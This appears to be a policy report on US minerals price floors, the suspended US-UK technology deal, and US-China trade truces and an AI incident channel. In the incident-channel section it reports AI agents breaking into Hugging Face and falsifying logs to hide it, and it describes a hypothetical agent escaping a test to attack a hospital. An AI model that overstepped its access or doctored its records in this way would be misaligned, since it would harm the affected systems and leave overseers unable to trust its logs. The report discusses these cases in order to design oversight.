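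It is unclear what the negotiators told the president in July. Three and a half weeks after the deadline, the main result of their work was still a proposal. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement Welcoming S&P Global’s Release of Critical Minerals Pricing* (2026) described a planned Agreement on Trade in Critical Minerals, under which governments would phase in price floors for individual minerals and enforce them at the border. Greer welcomed new price benchmarks from S&P Global, a private data company, for gallium, germanium, tungsten and antimony, among others. These might make the plan easier for Europeans to accept than a price calculated by the Pentagon would.

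A day earlier, on 6 August, Trump had imposed minimum import prices on polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels and chips. This was a separate Section 232 case, but it is the best available guide to how a mineral price floor might work. Importers face a minimum of $21 a kilogram for polysilicon and $100 for ingots and wafers, plus a 15% tariff on polysilicon products. Mondaq's *Recent Executive Actions Affecting Critical Minerals And Materials* (2026) explains that officials can adjust these terms for partners that take "substantially equivalent" action against imports, so an ally could earn relief by imposing similar restrictions. Companies that invest in American production can also negotiate relief, which would draw factories to the United States and away from allies.

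### Incoherence, a division of labour or leverage

Gray offers three readings of the conflict between the frameworks and the tariff threat. The pessimistic one is that officials are pursuing incompatible aims. The administration's spending is evidence for this. On 7 August Trump announced more than $2 billion of new investments in minerals companies and mining schools, all for American projects except $4.8 million for a mine in Madagascar. The Commerce Department also ordered that month that sellers of American tungsten scrap deal only with domestic buyers for 386 days, although Washington had asked Malaysia to promise not to restrict mineral exports to the United States.

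On a more optimistic reading, the policies complement each other. Allied refineries would supply the United States for the next decade while it built its own, and a common price floor would protect both from cheap Chinese metal. The plan is sensible, and the polysilicon proclamation has a mechanism that could support it. But investors in an Australian refinery would want to know whether it will still have enough customers after the American plants open.

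The third possibility is that Washington deliberately maintains the threat of tariffs so that partners accept its terms. Later decisions fit this explanation best. The United States also chose talks over immediate tariffs in Section 232 cases on aircraft in July 2026, and on wind turbines and robotics in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026). With the minerals case, that makes four such decisions, which looks deliberate. In the minerals case, though, Washington also had a reason to delay that was separate from leverage over allies, since tariffs in January could have upset the truce with China.

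A bank lending to a refinery has to allow for the tariff whichever reading is right. Gray therefore advised Australia to get a written exemption, or at least better terms under any minimum price, in a side letter to its framework before the July deadline. Mexico's experience suggests this will be difficult. Mexico has a minerals action plan with the United States, but SteelOrbis' *Mexico-US trade deal progress halts over steel tariffs* reports that wider trade talks between the two stalled in October 2026 because Washington would not make enough concessions on its 50% Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium.

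## When a trade dispute stops technology cooperation: the US-UK case

The United States stopped work on the first Technology Prosperity Deal within three months of signing it with Britain, because of disagreements over food, taxes and rules for social media.

### A technology deal that depended on a trade deal

On 8 May 2025 the two governments agreed the general terms of the Economic Prosperity Deal. According to *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the transatlantic business group BritishAmerican Business, the United States kept a 10% tariff on most British goods, on top of its ordinary duties, but reduced the higher rates it had announced for cars and aerospace products. Britain gave American farmers more access to its market. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that this included a duty-free quota of 13,000 tonnes of beef.

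Much of the rest was a promise to negotiate further, and the White House listed digital trade rules and better access for industrial and agricultural goods among the remaining subjects. The general terms were not legally binding and referred to a future agreement on technology.

President Trump and Keir Starmer signed that agreement on 18 September 2025. Two days earlier, the British government had announced that American companies would invest £31 billion in AI infrastructure and related technology. TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* attributes £22 billion of this to Microsoft and £5 billion to Google. The pledges were not part of the memorandum, so a company could withdraw without either government breaking a commitment. The British government presented them as investment in Britain, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the deal as a way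 of exporting American technology.

### How Washington stopped it

The memorandum would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" in formalising and implementing the trade deal. At the start of December 2025, that progress looked reasonable. The British Department for Business and Trade's *UK-US Trade* (2025) reported constructive talks on possible American tariffs on medicines and heavy trucks, and on the same day the United States announced an agreement in principle on drug pricing. On 16 December, British officials confirmed that Washington had paused the technology deal.

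Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* reports that Kratsios made resuming work conditional on Britain making "substantial progress" in the trade talks. The British government replied that it wanted to resume as quickly as possible. Peter Kyle, the trade secretary, had been in Washington the week before, and the two sides had agreed to continue negotiating in the new year.

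Kratsios's condition was narrower than the one in the memorandum, which does not specify whose progress counts. BritishAmerican Business' *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review* found that the beef and car quotas were working, but talks on steel and aluminium had stalled and there was little movement on non-tariff barriers. Some of the delay was American, since only Washington could lower the US steel tariffs. On this evidence, either government could have argued that there had or had not been substantive progress.

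The condition also let the United States avoid the memorandum's exit clause and its 180-day notice period. It could stop without giving a formal reason or a date for reviewing the decision. "Suspend" may not be the right word, because the governments don't seem to have declared the memorandum operative.

Oversight of the deal depended on the same condition. When an MP asked in October 2025 how the government would monitor delivery, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to a ministerial working group (Narayan, 2025, *Trade Agreements*). The trade dispute delayed that group too, leaving no body that could discuss the delay. In May 2026, an MP was still asking who its members were (UK Parliament, 2026).

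### Which dispute mattered

Officials gave different explanations for the pause. American officials were frustrated by online safety rules, the digital services tax and food safety restrictions, according to a New York Times report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The Financial Times put more weight on rules for food and industrial goods. A British official quoted in City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* called the pause "hardball negotiating" over food standards and industrial regulation, but City AM noted that the chancellor had just decided to keep the digital tax.

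The uncertainty probably helped Washington. British negotiators could not tell which concession would restart the deal, and if they made one, the United States could ask for another.

#### Food and industrial standards

Britain bans hormone-treated beef and chlorine-washed chicken, both of which American producers sell at home. Under the trade deal's general terms, imported food must meet the importing country's standards. British ministers could say they had kept their promise by admitting more beef under the same rules. American negotiators could reply that the promise to improve market access means little if those rules keep their products out. The trade deal supports both arguments, so the technology deal depended on a disagreement that negotiators had left unresolved in May.

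Britain has since moved further from the American position. In September 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that Britain was closing its market to American goods by aligning with European rules, according to The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit* (2026). In November, Britain and the European Union agreed that Britain would follow EU rules on food and plants from March 2028, according to LBC's *Retailers welcome new UK-EU deal as ‘big win’ for smoother trade*. The UK government's *'Costs cut': Prime Minister secures deal with EU to cut costs* estimates that this could add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy by 2040. A British government is unlikely to give up this deal to revive a technology memorandum.

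#### The Digital Services Tax

Since April 2020, Britain has charged a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services and more than £25 million of that from British users. The first £25 million from British users is exempt, so a company earning £1 billion from them would normally owe 2% of £975 million, or £19.5 million. Estimates of how much the tax raises range from about £800 million to £1 billion a year.

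Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) explains that Britain introduced the tax as a stopgap until governments reformed international tax rules, which they never did. Supporters argue that large technology companies would otherwise pay too little tax where their users are. The United States objects that the tax singles out American companies. The thresholds do not mention nationality, but Dan Neidle, a British tax analyst, says that in practice the tax falls almost entirely on American businesses. TaxWatch's *Donald Trump claims the UK's digital services tax overwhelmingly targets US tech* uses new data to dispute this.

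The threats grew during 2026. In April, Trump warned of a "big tariff" on Britain over the tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026) reported the next threat in June. Greer said in August that the threat was serious but had no deadline, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site summarising an interview. He pointed to Canada as a country that had backed down over a similar tax. That example gives Britain little reason to do the same, since the United States has still imposed a 50% tariff on some Canadian products.

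#### Online safety

The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has been able to enforce those duties since March 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) suggests that Washington may object to the rules even more than to the tax. The rules are also harder to bargain over, because negotiators could settle on a 1% tax but cannot easily halve a duty to remove illegal material. British ministers said in December 2025 that they would not negotiate away either digital regulation or the tax.

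### A partial revival

The nuclear part of the deal restarted first. Varun Chandra, Starmer's trade envoy to the United States, met Greer at Davos in January 2026 and agreed to restart it, according to Liberal.gr's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* adds that officials were discussing a joint summit on fusion. The parts on AI and quantum computing remained stalled, according to a summary of the same report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

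Nuclear power was an easier place to begin because companies in each country wanted something from the other country, and their projects do not depend on British social media policy. The British company Centrica and the American company X-energy plan to build reactors at Hartlepool, in north-east England, while Rolls-Royce is seeking an American licence for its small reactors.

OpenAI pulled out of the £31 billion package of company investment pledges in April 2026, according to a Guardian report that Kirkwood cites. Its withdrawal may have been unrelated to the suspension. Kirkwood also describes strong public opposition to new data centres, which could slow the remaining projects even if the two governments settled every trade dispute.

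Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July. He had suggested beforehand that he would enforce technology regulation more firmly, but in August his government said it was open to discussing the digital tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, calls this a concession. It may be a small one, since Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would replace the tax only once a "global solution" was in place, which is close to the original 2020 plan. That solution would need American agreement, so the United States could end the British tax by accepting an international one.

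In a September letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax say civil society* (2026), civil society groups asked Burnham to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies.

Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September. Around the visit, the two governments announced a separate partnership between their defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the partnership had no published timetable, budget or list of projects. Still, the announcement shows that the White House was willing to start new AI work with Britain while the civilian deal was stuck, at least where the American military would benefit.

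By late October, Kirkwood still considered the revival partial, with the digital tax and online safety unresolved. Neither government appears to have announced a full resumption since then, and a new dispute has begun. Britain is considering charging people who use only streaming services the £180 annual licence fee that funds the BBC. The US State Department warned that this could harm companies such as Netflix and Disney, according to London Loves Business' *‘No problem’ says Labour as Trump administration takes aim at BBC*. Jonathan Reynolds, now the business secretary, replied that the two countries could exchange "frank views" and still work together. The government expects to publish its plans before Christmas.

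### What happened to the AI institutes

The British and American AI institutes kept working together. UK AISI's list of publications includes one new bilateral test with the American institute between December 2025 and late October 2026, an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven months into the suspension.

The suspension does little to explain why the institutes published only one joint test in ten months. Their previous bilateral test on the list, of OpenAI's o1, was in December 2024, so they had already gone a year without publishing another when the United States paused the deal. They still met through the international network of institutes, including in Seoul in July 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes parallel testing agreements that the company reached with both institutes.

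The institutes had their own memorandum from 2024, which the technology deal left unchanged, so they didn't need a new ministerial agreement to test a Chinese model that interested both governments. Work that the 2025 deal would have started, such as joint research programmes in AI for science and a taskforce on measuring quantum computers, was more exposed to the trade dispute because it had no earlier agreement to support it.

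Publications do not show, however, whether the suspension delayed staff exchanges or work on measurement standards. The institutes also depended on political consent in matters other than trade. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies, on security grounds, to withhold new models from British testers. That request threatened the British institute's work more directly than the suspension had.

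Meanwhile, Britain looked for other partners. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed working on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute published a joint statement with Germany in June.

### Was the deal worth rescuing?

In June 2026, with much of the deal still stalled, Kyle proposed a similar one with the European Union. He said the American deal had taken three months to negotiate and had led to £300 billion of commercial activity (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The memorandum is unlikely to have produced that much. The figure is almost ten times the company pledges announced with the deal, and close to the £331 billion value of all trade between Britain and the United States in the year to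 June 2025. It must include a lot of activity that companies would have undertaken anyway or had only promised.

The trade association techUK (2026) makes a more modest case. It took British technology companies to Washington in June and met officials who regarded Britain as a trusted partner in AI and cybersecurity. Its members want easier access to American customers and data, and regular contact between governments can help with that whether or not the memorandum is in effect.

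Critics think Britain is in a weak bargaining position. Fattahi (2025) argues in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* that Britain cannot easily both attract American investment and keep its regulatory independence while it relies on American companies for computing power. Kirkwood doubts how much Britain would gain from the deal and worries that the government might give up digital regulation to get it. The campaigner Tim Bierley, quoted in ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*, warns that each concession will invite further demands.

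The timing gives Bierley's view some support, since the pause followed the drug-pricing agreement by about two weeks. But Britain has also gained from negotiating. In December 2025 it was paying 25% on steel exports to the United States when other countries faced up to 50%, and 10% on cars. Those terms are worth more to British exporters than anything in the technology memorandum, which commits no money. Britain could therefore refuse to change its food and online safety laws without losing much if only the technology deal were at stake. The threatened 100% tariff is more serious because it could cause losses far greater than the revenue from the digital tax.

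The memorandum could also make it awkward for Britain to introduce a new AI law if Washington treated the law as a failure to cooperate, although the text does not require Britain to weaken any rule. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, noted that the memorandum's language on promoting innovation left out the emphasis on assurance and protecting citizens in Britain's own AI plan.

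### Safer drafting and its price

The negotiators could have reduced the risk in several ways, but Washington would have had to agree to each of them.

| Drafting choice | Likely effect in December 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start on signature | No unmet condition for Washington to cite | Washington loses leverage and may refuse to sign |
| List the trade steps required, with dates | Both sides can check whether the condition is met | Longer talks; the digital tax might be on the list |
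| Start each field separately | Nuclear, AI and quantum work can proceed at different speeds | More negotiation; Washington can hold back what Britain wants most |
| Give written notice and reasons before a pause | Britain learns which dispute to settle | Britain accepts the same duty |
| Set up the working group on signature | Ministers have somewhere to raise the dispute | Very little |

The simplest solution would have been for the agreement to take effect on signature, which the United States accepted in its later deal with Sweden. But Sweden belongs to the EU, which negotiates tariffs for its members, so Washington had no Swedish trade deal to link to the technology agreement. Britain was in the middle of trade talks and wanted a signing ceremony during Trump's state visit. It might have had to choose between securing this safer clause and signing during the visit.

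A list of required steps would have been fairer, but not necessarily better for Britain. If the list had covered only opening the beef and car quotas, Britain could have shown that it had done its part. If Washington had insisted on including the digital tax, Britain would have had to refuse the deal or promise in writing to repeal the tax. The vague wording let both governments sign in September and argue later about what was required.

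Separate starting conditions would probably have been the best compromise. The two governments lost several weeks and then treated nuclear power separately anyway. A requirement to give reasons would also have been useful and had few drawbacks.

Industry groups have proposed a more ambitious solution. CCIA's *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, points out that the memorandum contains none of the binding rules usual in a services trade agreement, and recommends building a digital trade agreement on top of it. techUK has also called for binding trade commitments. Such an agreement could give Britain a legal remedy if the United States broke its terms, but negotiating it could take years, and American companies would want it to cover the tax and digital regulation. CCIA has already called for Britain to repeal the tax. To secure the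 technology deal, Britain might have to make the concessions it refused in 2025.

Even then, the protection would be limited. Trump said in June that his tariff threat would override existing trade deals with Britain, according to El Balad. Negotiators could better protect the technical work by naming the AI institutes' 2024 memorandum in the text and stating that a trade dispute does not affect it. This would take one sentence and would not reduce either government's leverage over tariffs.

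## Agreements between rivals: the United States and China

The United States and China each fear that the other will cut off critical supplies or mistake an AI accident for an attack. China refines most of the metals, such as gallium, that American makers of chips and magnets need, and the United States controls whether China can buy the most advanced AI chips. The United States and the United Kingdom had neither fear when they disagreed over food, taxes and online safety.

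Their agreements are therefore less ambitious than those between allies. American and Chinese officials want to avoid accidents and delay the next supply cut-off while each country develops substitutes for what it buys from the other. Neither country wants to share its best technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping had just called on the two countries to use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. But China has banned exports of magnet-making technology since 2023.

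### The minerals truce

Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered some tariffs and China eased some export restrictions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Trump wrote that these minerals would flow "openly and freely".

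China did much less than that. It kept the April 2025 licences for rare earths and suspended its October 2025 rules only until 10 November 2026. Its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States ends on 27 November 2026 (Sharma, 2025, *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw*). China also kept the suspended rules on its books, so it could bring them back by letting the suspensions expire.

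American complaints about shortages continued. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reported in May that the April 2025 controls still tightly restricted some rare earths. After a summit in Beijing that month, the White House said China would address the problem, but the Chinese commerce ministry's summary did not mention rare earths. In September the White House was still working on the shortages, "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels".

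Neither government has defined an appropriate level. Licensing lets Chinese officials slow supply by taking longer over applications, and a buyer cannot easily tell a delay from a refusal. A firmer promise would set a deadline for deciding each application, or a monthly tonnage based on shipments before April 2025. If China broke that promise, the United States could then show it.

At the September summit the two governments extended the truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China then extended its suspensions in two steps. The table shows the status of its controls in late November, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

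| China's export measure | Status | End date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 rules on rare earths, processing equipment and some foreign-made goods | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| Stricter reviews of graphite for the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | In force | None |
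| General licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | In force | None |
| Ban on sales to American military users | In force | None |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that this was an extension of the suspension and "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

The truce is under strain. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said the new rules violated what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures. It nevertheless extended the gallium suspension eight days later. On 25 November Washington announced a planned 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and the ministry again reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle these disputes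 at the G20 summit in Miami, scheduled for 14 and 15 December according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

China has extended a suspension until January, but two months of supply is not much use to a company planning a factory. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research that found American firms affected by the 2018–19 trade conflict took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. The extension gives a company that has already paid for a second source little reason to drop it.

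The truce is better at giving both countries time to reduce their dependence on each other. American and allied refineries will take years to open, and China is meanwhile developing its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that the United States will license for sale to China, because they were building up domestic production. If both efforts succeed, a future cut-off will do less damage, but each government will also have less to lose by starting one.

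### The Board of Trade

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments chartered a Board of Trade, a standing body of officials from both sides that manages trade in non-sensitive goods. It began work in September, alongside a Board of Investment. Its first result was a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Board of Trade also has a working group on barriers to farm trade. When the presidents met again in November, the first official accounts still gave no date for the tariff cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

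Trivium China (2026), a research firm, thought the board could resolve problems quietly, without raising each one at a summit. The firm called rare earths and critical minerals "the real test case". But the board covers non-sensitive goods, so it seems to have no authority over rare earths, which both governments treat as a security matter. The minerals truce still depends on the two presidents and their senior negotiators, who have to renew it every few months.

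### What each government wrote about AI

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's foreign ministry led one side, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the other. The Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal reports in *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* that they did not meet again under that arrangement. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. The two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

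The presidents approved the dialogue and the alert channel in Washington later that week, and each government published its own account. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese account is a list of eight points in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

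| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish an artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" | Agreed to establish a communication channel |
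| Tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way | Agreed recommendations for better treatment | An arrangement for reciprocal cuts, which the leaders told officials to carry out |
| Rare earths | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |

The sentences on AI match so closely that the negotiators probably agreed on them in advance. The most visible difference is what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and it has continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference in terms would matter if officials later defined reportable incidents by the kind of system involved, because an AI agent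 can break into a computer network without being superintelligent.

Both texts leave out most of what an official would need to send or answer an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents count or what notice each side would give. Neither text names a responsible office or sets a date for opening the channel. They are parallel announcements, without the notice periods or review dates found in even the weakest of the American memorandums with allies.

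### What an incident channel needs

An AI agent could plausibly escape an American company's test, break into a Shanghai hospital's network, copy patient records and disable the appointment system. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

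**Domestic reporting.** The US government can warn China's about an incident only if the company involved has reported it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Voluntary reporting can be slow, as it was when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian health data portal. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 generally gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. Chinese rules give network operators only hours to report a serious cyber incident. In the Shanghai case, the Chinese government could therefore hear from the hospital long before the US government heard from the company, and it would know only that someone had attacked a hospital from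 American servers.

Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent could itself trigger a warning, which would require the United States to report the Shanghai break-in as soon as it knew the agent was inside. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the United States might not report the break-in until patients could not get treatment. A low threshold produces more warnings, and a rival learns something about what American agents can do from each one, while a high threshold saves embarrassment but delays the warning until after the damage.

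The threshold should depend on an incident's effect rather than its cause. Officials can see at once that a hospital's computers have stopped working. But Richardson, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块*, points out that they often cannot tell quickly whether a state, an individual or an accident was responsible.

Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution. In the Shanghai case, the American team would have to confirm where the agent came from, stop it and find out what else it had reached. If the agent had falsified its logs, as those in the Hugging Face case did, the team would need separate records of network traffic. CAISI has much of the expertise, but responding to emergency calls from Beijing at any hour is different work from testing models before release.

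**Protection of secrets.** A first message could give the time of the break-in, the affected system, the internet addresses the agent used and whether it was still running. It would not have to identify the model or explain how the company built it. Disclosing the software flaw that let the agent in is harder. The hospital needs to know about the flaw to keep the next intruder out, but American hospitals may run the same software. Washington could tell the software's maker first and Beijing once a repair was ready, but this would leave the Shanghai hospital exposed for longer. Beijing also has secrets to protect, because a full reply would show which of its systems the agent had entered. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two governments protect such information.

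Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. An incident affecting one hospital probably should not, but the official on duty would still need authority to send a warning without first getting approval from several agencies. Separately, the two armed forces have agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua, which could provide a second route for military incidents.

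The receiving government also has to answer and believe the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The message is hard to believe because a government that had ordered the attack on the hospital could also call it an accident. A warning that arrives before the hospital notices anything, with instructions for blocking the agent, would be much more convincing than an explanation a week later.

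### What the Shenzhen meetings produced

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the next summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

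The meeting produced little in writing on AI. According to China's official account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting the same week. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi proposed to Trump that the two countries prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but does not include Trump's reply. The leaders also issued a declaration with President Putin of Russia, but Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes its commitments as being about nuclear weapons.

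American officials claimed more to the press. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing it in two ways. One version requires a human in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other only before the launch of a "major military operation". Ship defences that shoot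 down missiles automatically would break the first rule but not the second. Without a written text, outsiders cannot tell which rule, if either, the presidents accepted.

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this position, and the Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It covered far fewer decisions than Bessent's statement, but both governments had put it in writing.

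In mid-November, just before the summit, VOA reported, citing Reuters, that the incident channel was not yet operational and that senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Neither government appears to have announced since that the channel has opened or that the exchange on testing took place.

### Whether the rivalry leaves room for more

Supporters of the talks mostly make modest claims for them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought a small agreement could support later ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make relations less dependent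 on the two presidents.

In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (2026), who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither country will slow down alone for fear of falling behind. Li proposes a system for warning of risks and reporting incidents, and agreed limits on the most dangerous conduct. Li also argues that responsible countries should not use core technology as a bargaining chip or block AI supply chains on broad security grounds. This is almost certainly a criticism of American chip controls, though the same criticism could be made of China's mineral controls.

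Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be about as much as the relationship allows. In McGuire's view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, similarly predicted that future contacts would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Some Chinese scholars agree. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's decision to compete, and Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

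Recent events support the sceptics on almost everything except the channel itself. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On the day Xi's visit ended, four senators proposed banning certain Chinese optical modules, the parts that connect computers inside AI data centres, from sensitive government systems. Li's limits on dangerous conduct would require each country to give up something it might use to get ahead. An accident warning requires much less, because neither country gains if the other mistakes a runaway agent for an attack. McGuire also accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. The disagreement is mainly about what could follow a working channel, and neither side will have much evidence on that until a channel exists.

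### One summit package for AI and minerals

The United States and China have discussed AI and minerals at the same summits, largely through the same people. Bessent leads US relations with China and negotiates with He Lifeng on both trade and AI.

This has probably helped the AI talks start. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 had its own diplomats and met once. The 2026 dialogue has had a series of presidential meetings to prepare for, and the two governments went from agreeing to talk in May to agreeing on an incident channel in September. However, AI agents had broken into real systems in the meantime, which gave both governments a new reason to act. Trade negotiators with regular access to their presidents can also get quick decisions on AI questions for which a technical agency might wait months.

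The drawback is that a trade dispute can now directly affect the safety talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule. Chinese officials are therefore discussing AI accidents with the man whose staff helped restrict China's access to AI chips. Either side might also start to use incident warnings to bargain for chips or gallium.

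China has stopped safety talks over unrelated disputes before. It suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. This time, the Shenzhen summit and the extension of the gallium suspension both went ahead despite the chip rule. That is mildly encouraging, though China had strong trade reasons to keep both, and the incident channel did not yet exist, so China could not have suspended it.

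A short, separate agreement could protect the channel between the United States and China, as the British and American AI institutes' own memorandum helped protect their work from the trade dispute. The presidents could open the channel at a summit and then hand it to technical staff. The agreement would commit both governments to test the channel every month and keep it running during trade and military disputes. Keeping chip controls out of the September talks on the alert system was a step in this direction. Both governments would lose the option of withholding warnings to gain an advantage elsewhere, but this is a small loss if each believes that it might one day need a warning itself.

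## Judging whether an agreement has been carried out

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 was still not working in mid-November. Allies can also announce agreements before they produce results. When the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, signed a minerals memorandum with the United States in April 2026, he said that "the real test will be the execution of this project", according to NTD's *US, EU Sign Preliminary Partnership Deal on Critical Minerals* (2026). He also called the memorandum a "very concrete delivery", although the two sides had so far only signed it.

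### Five questions to ask

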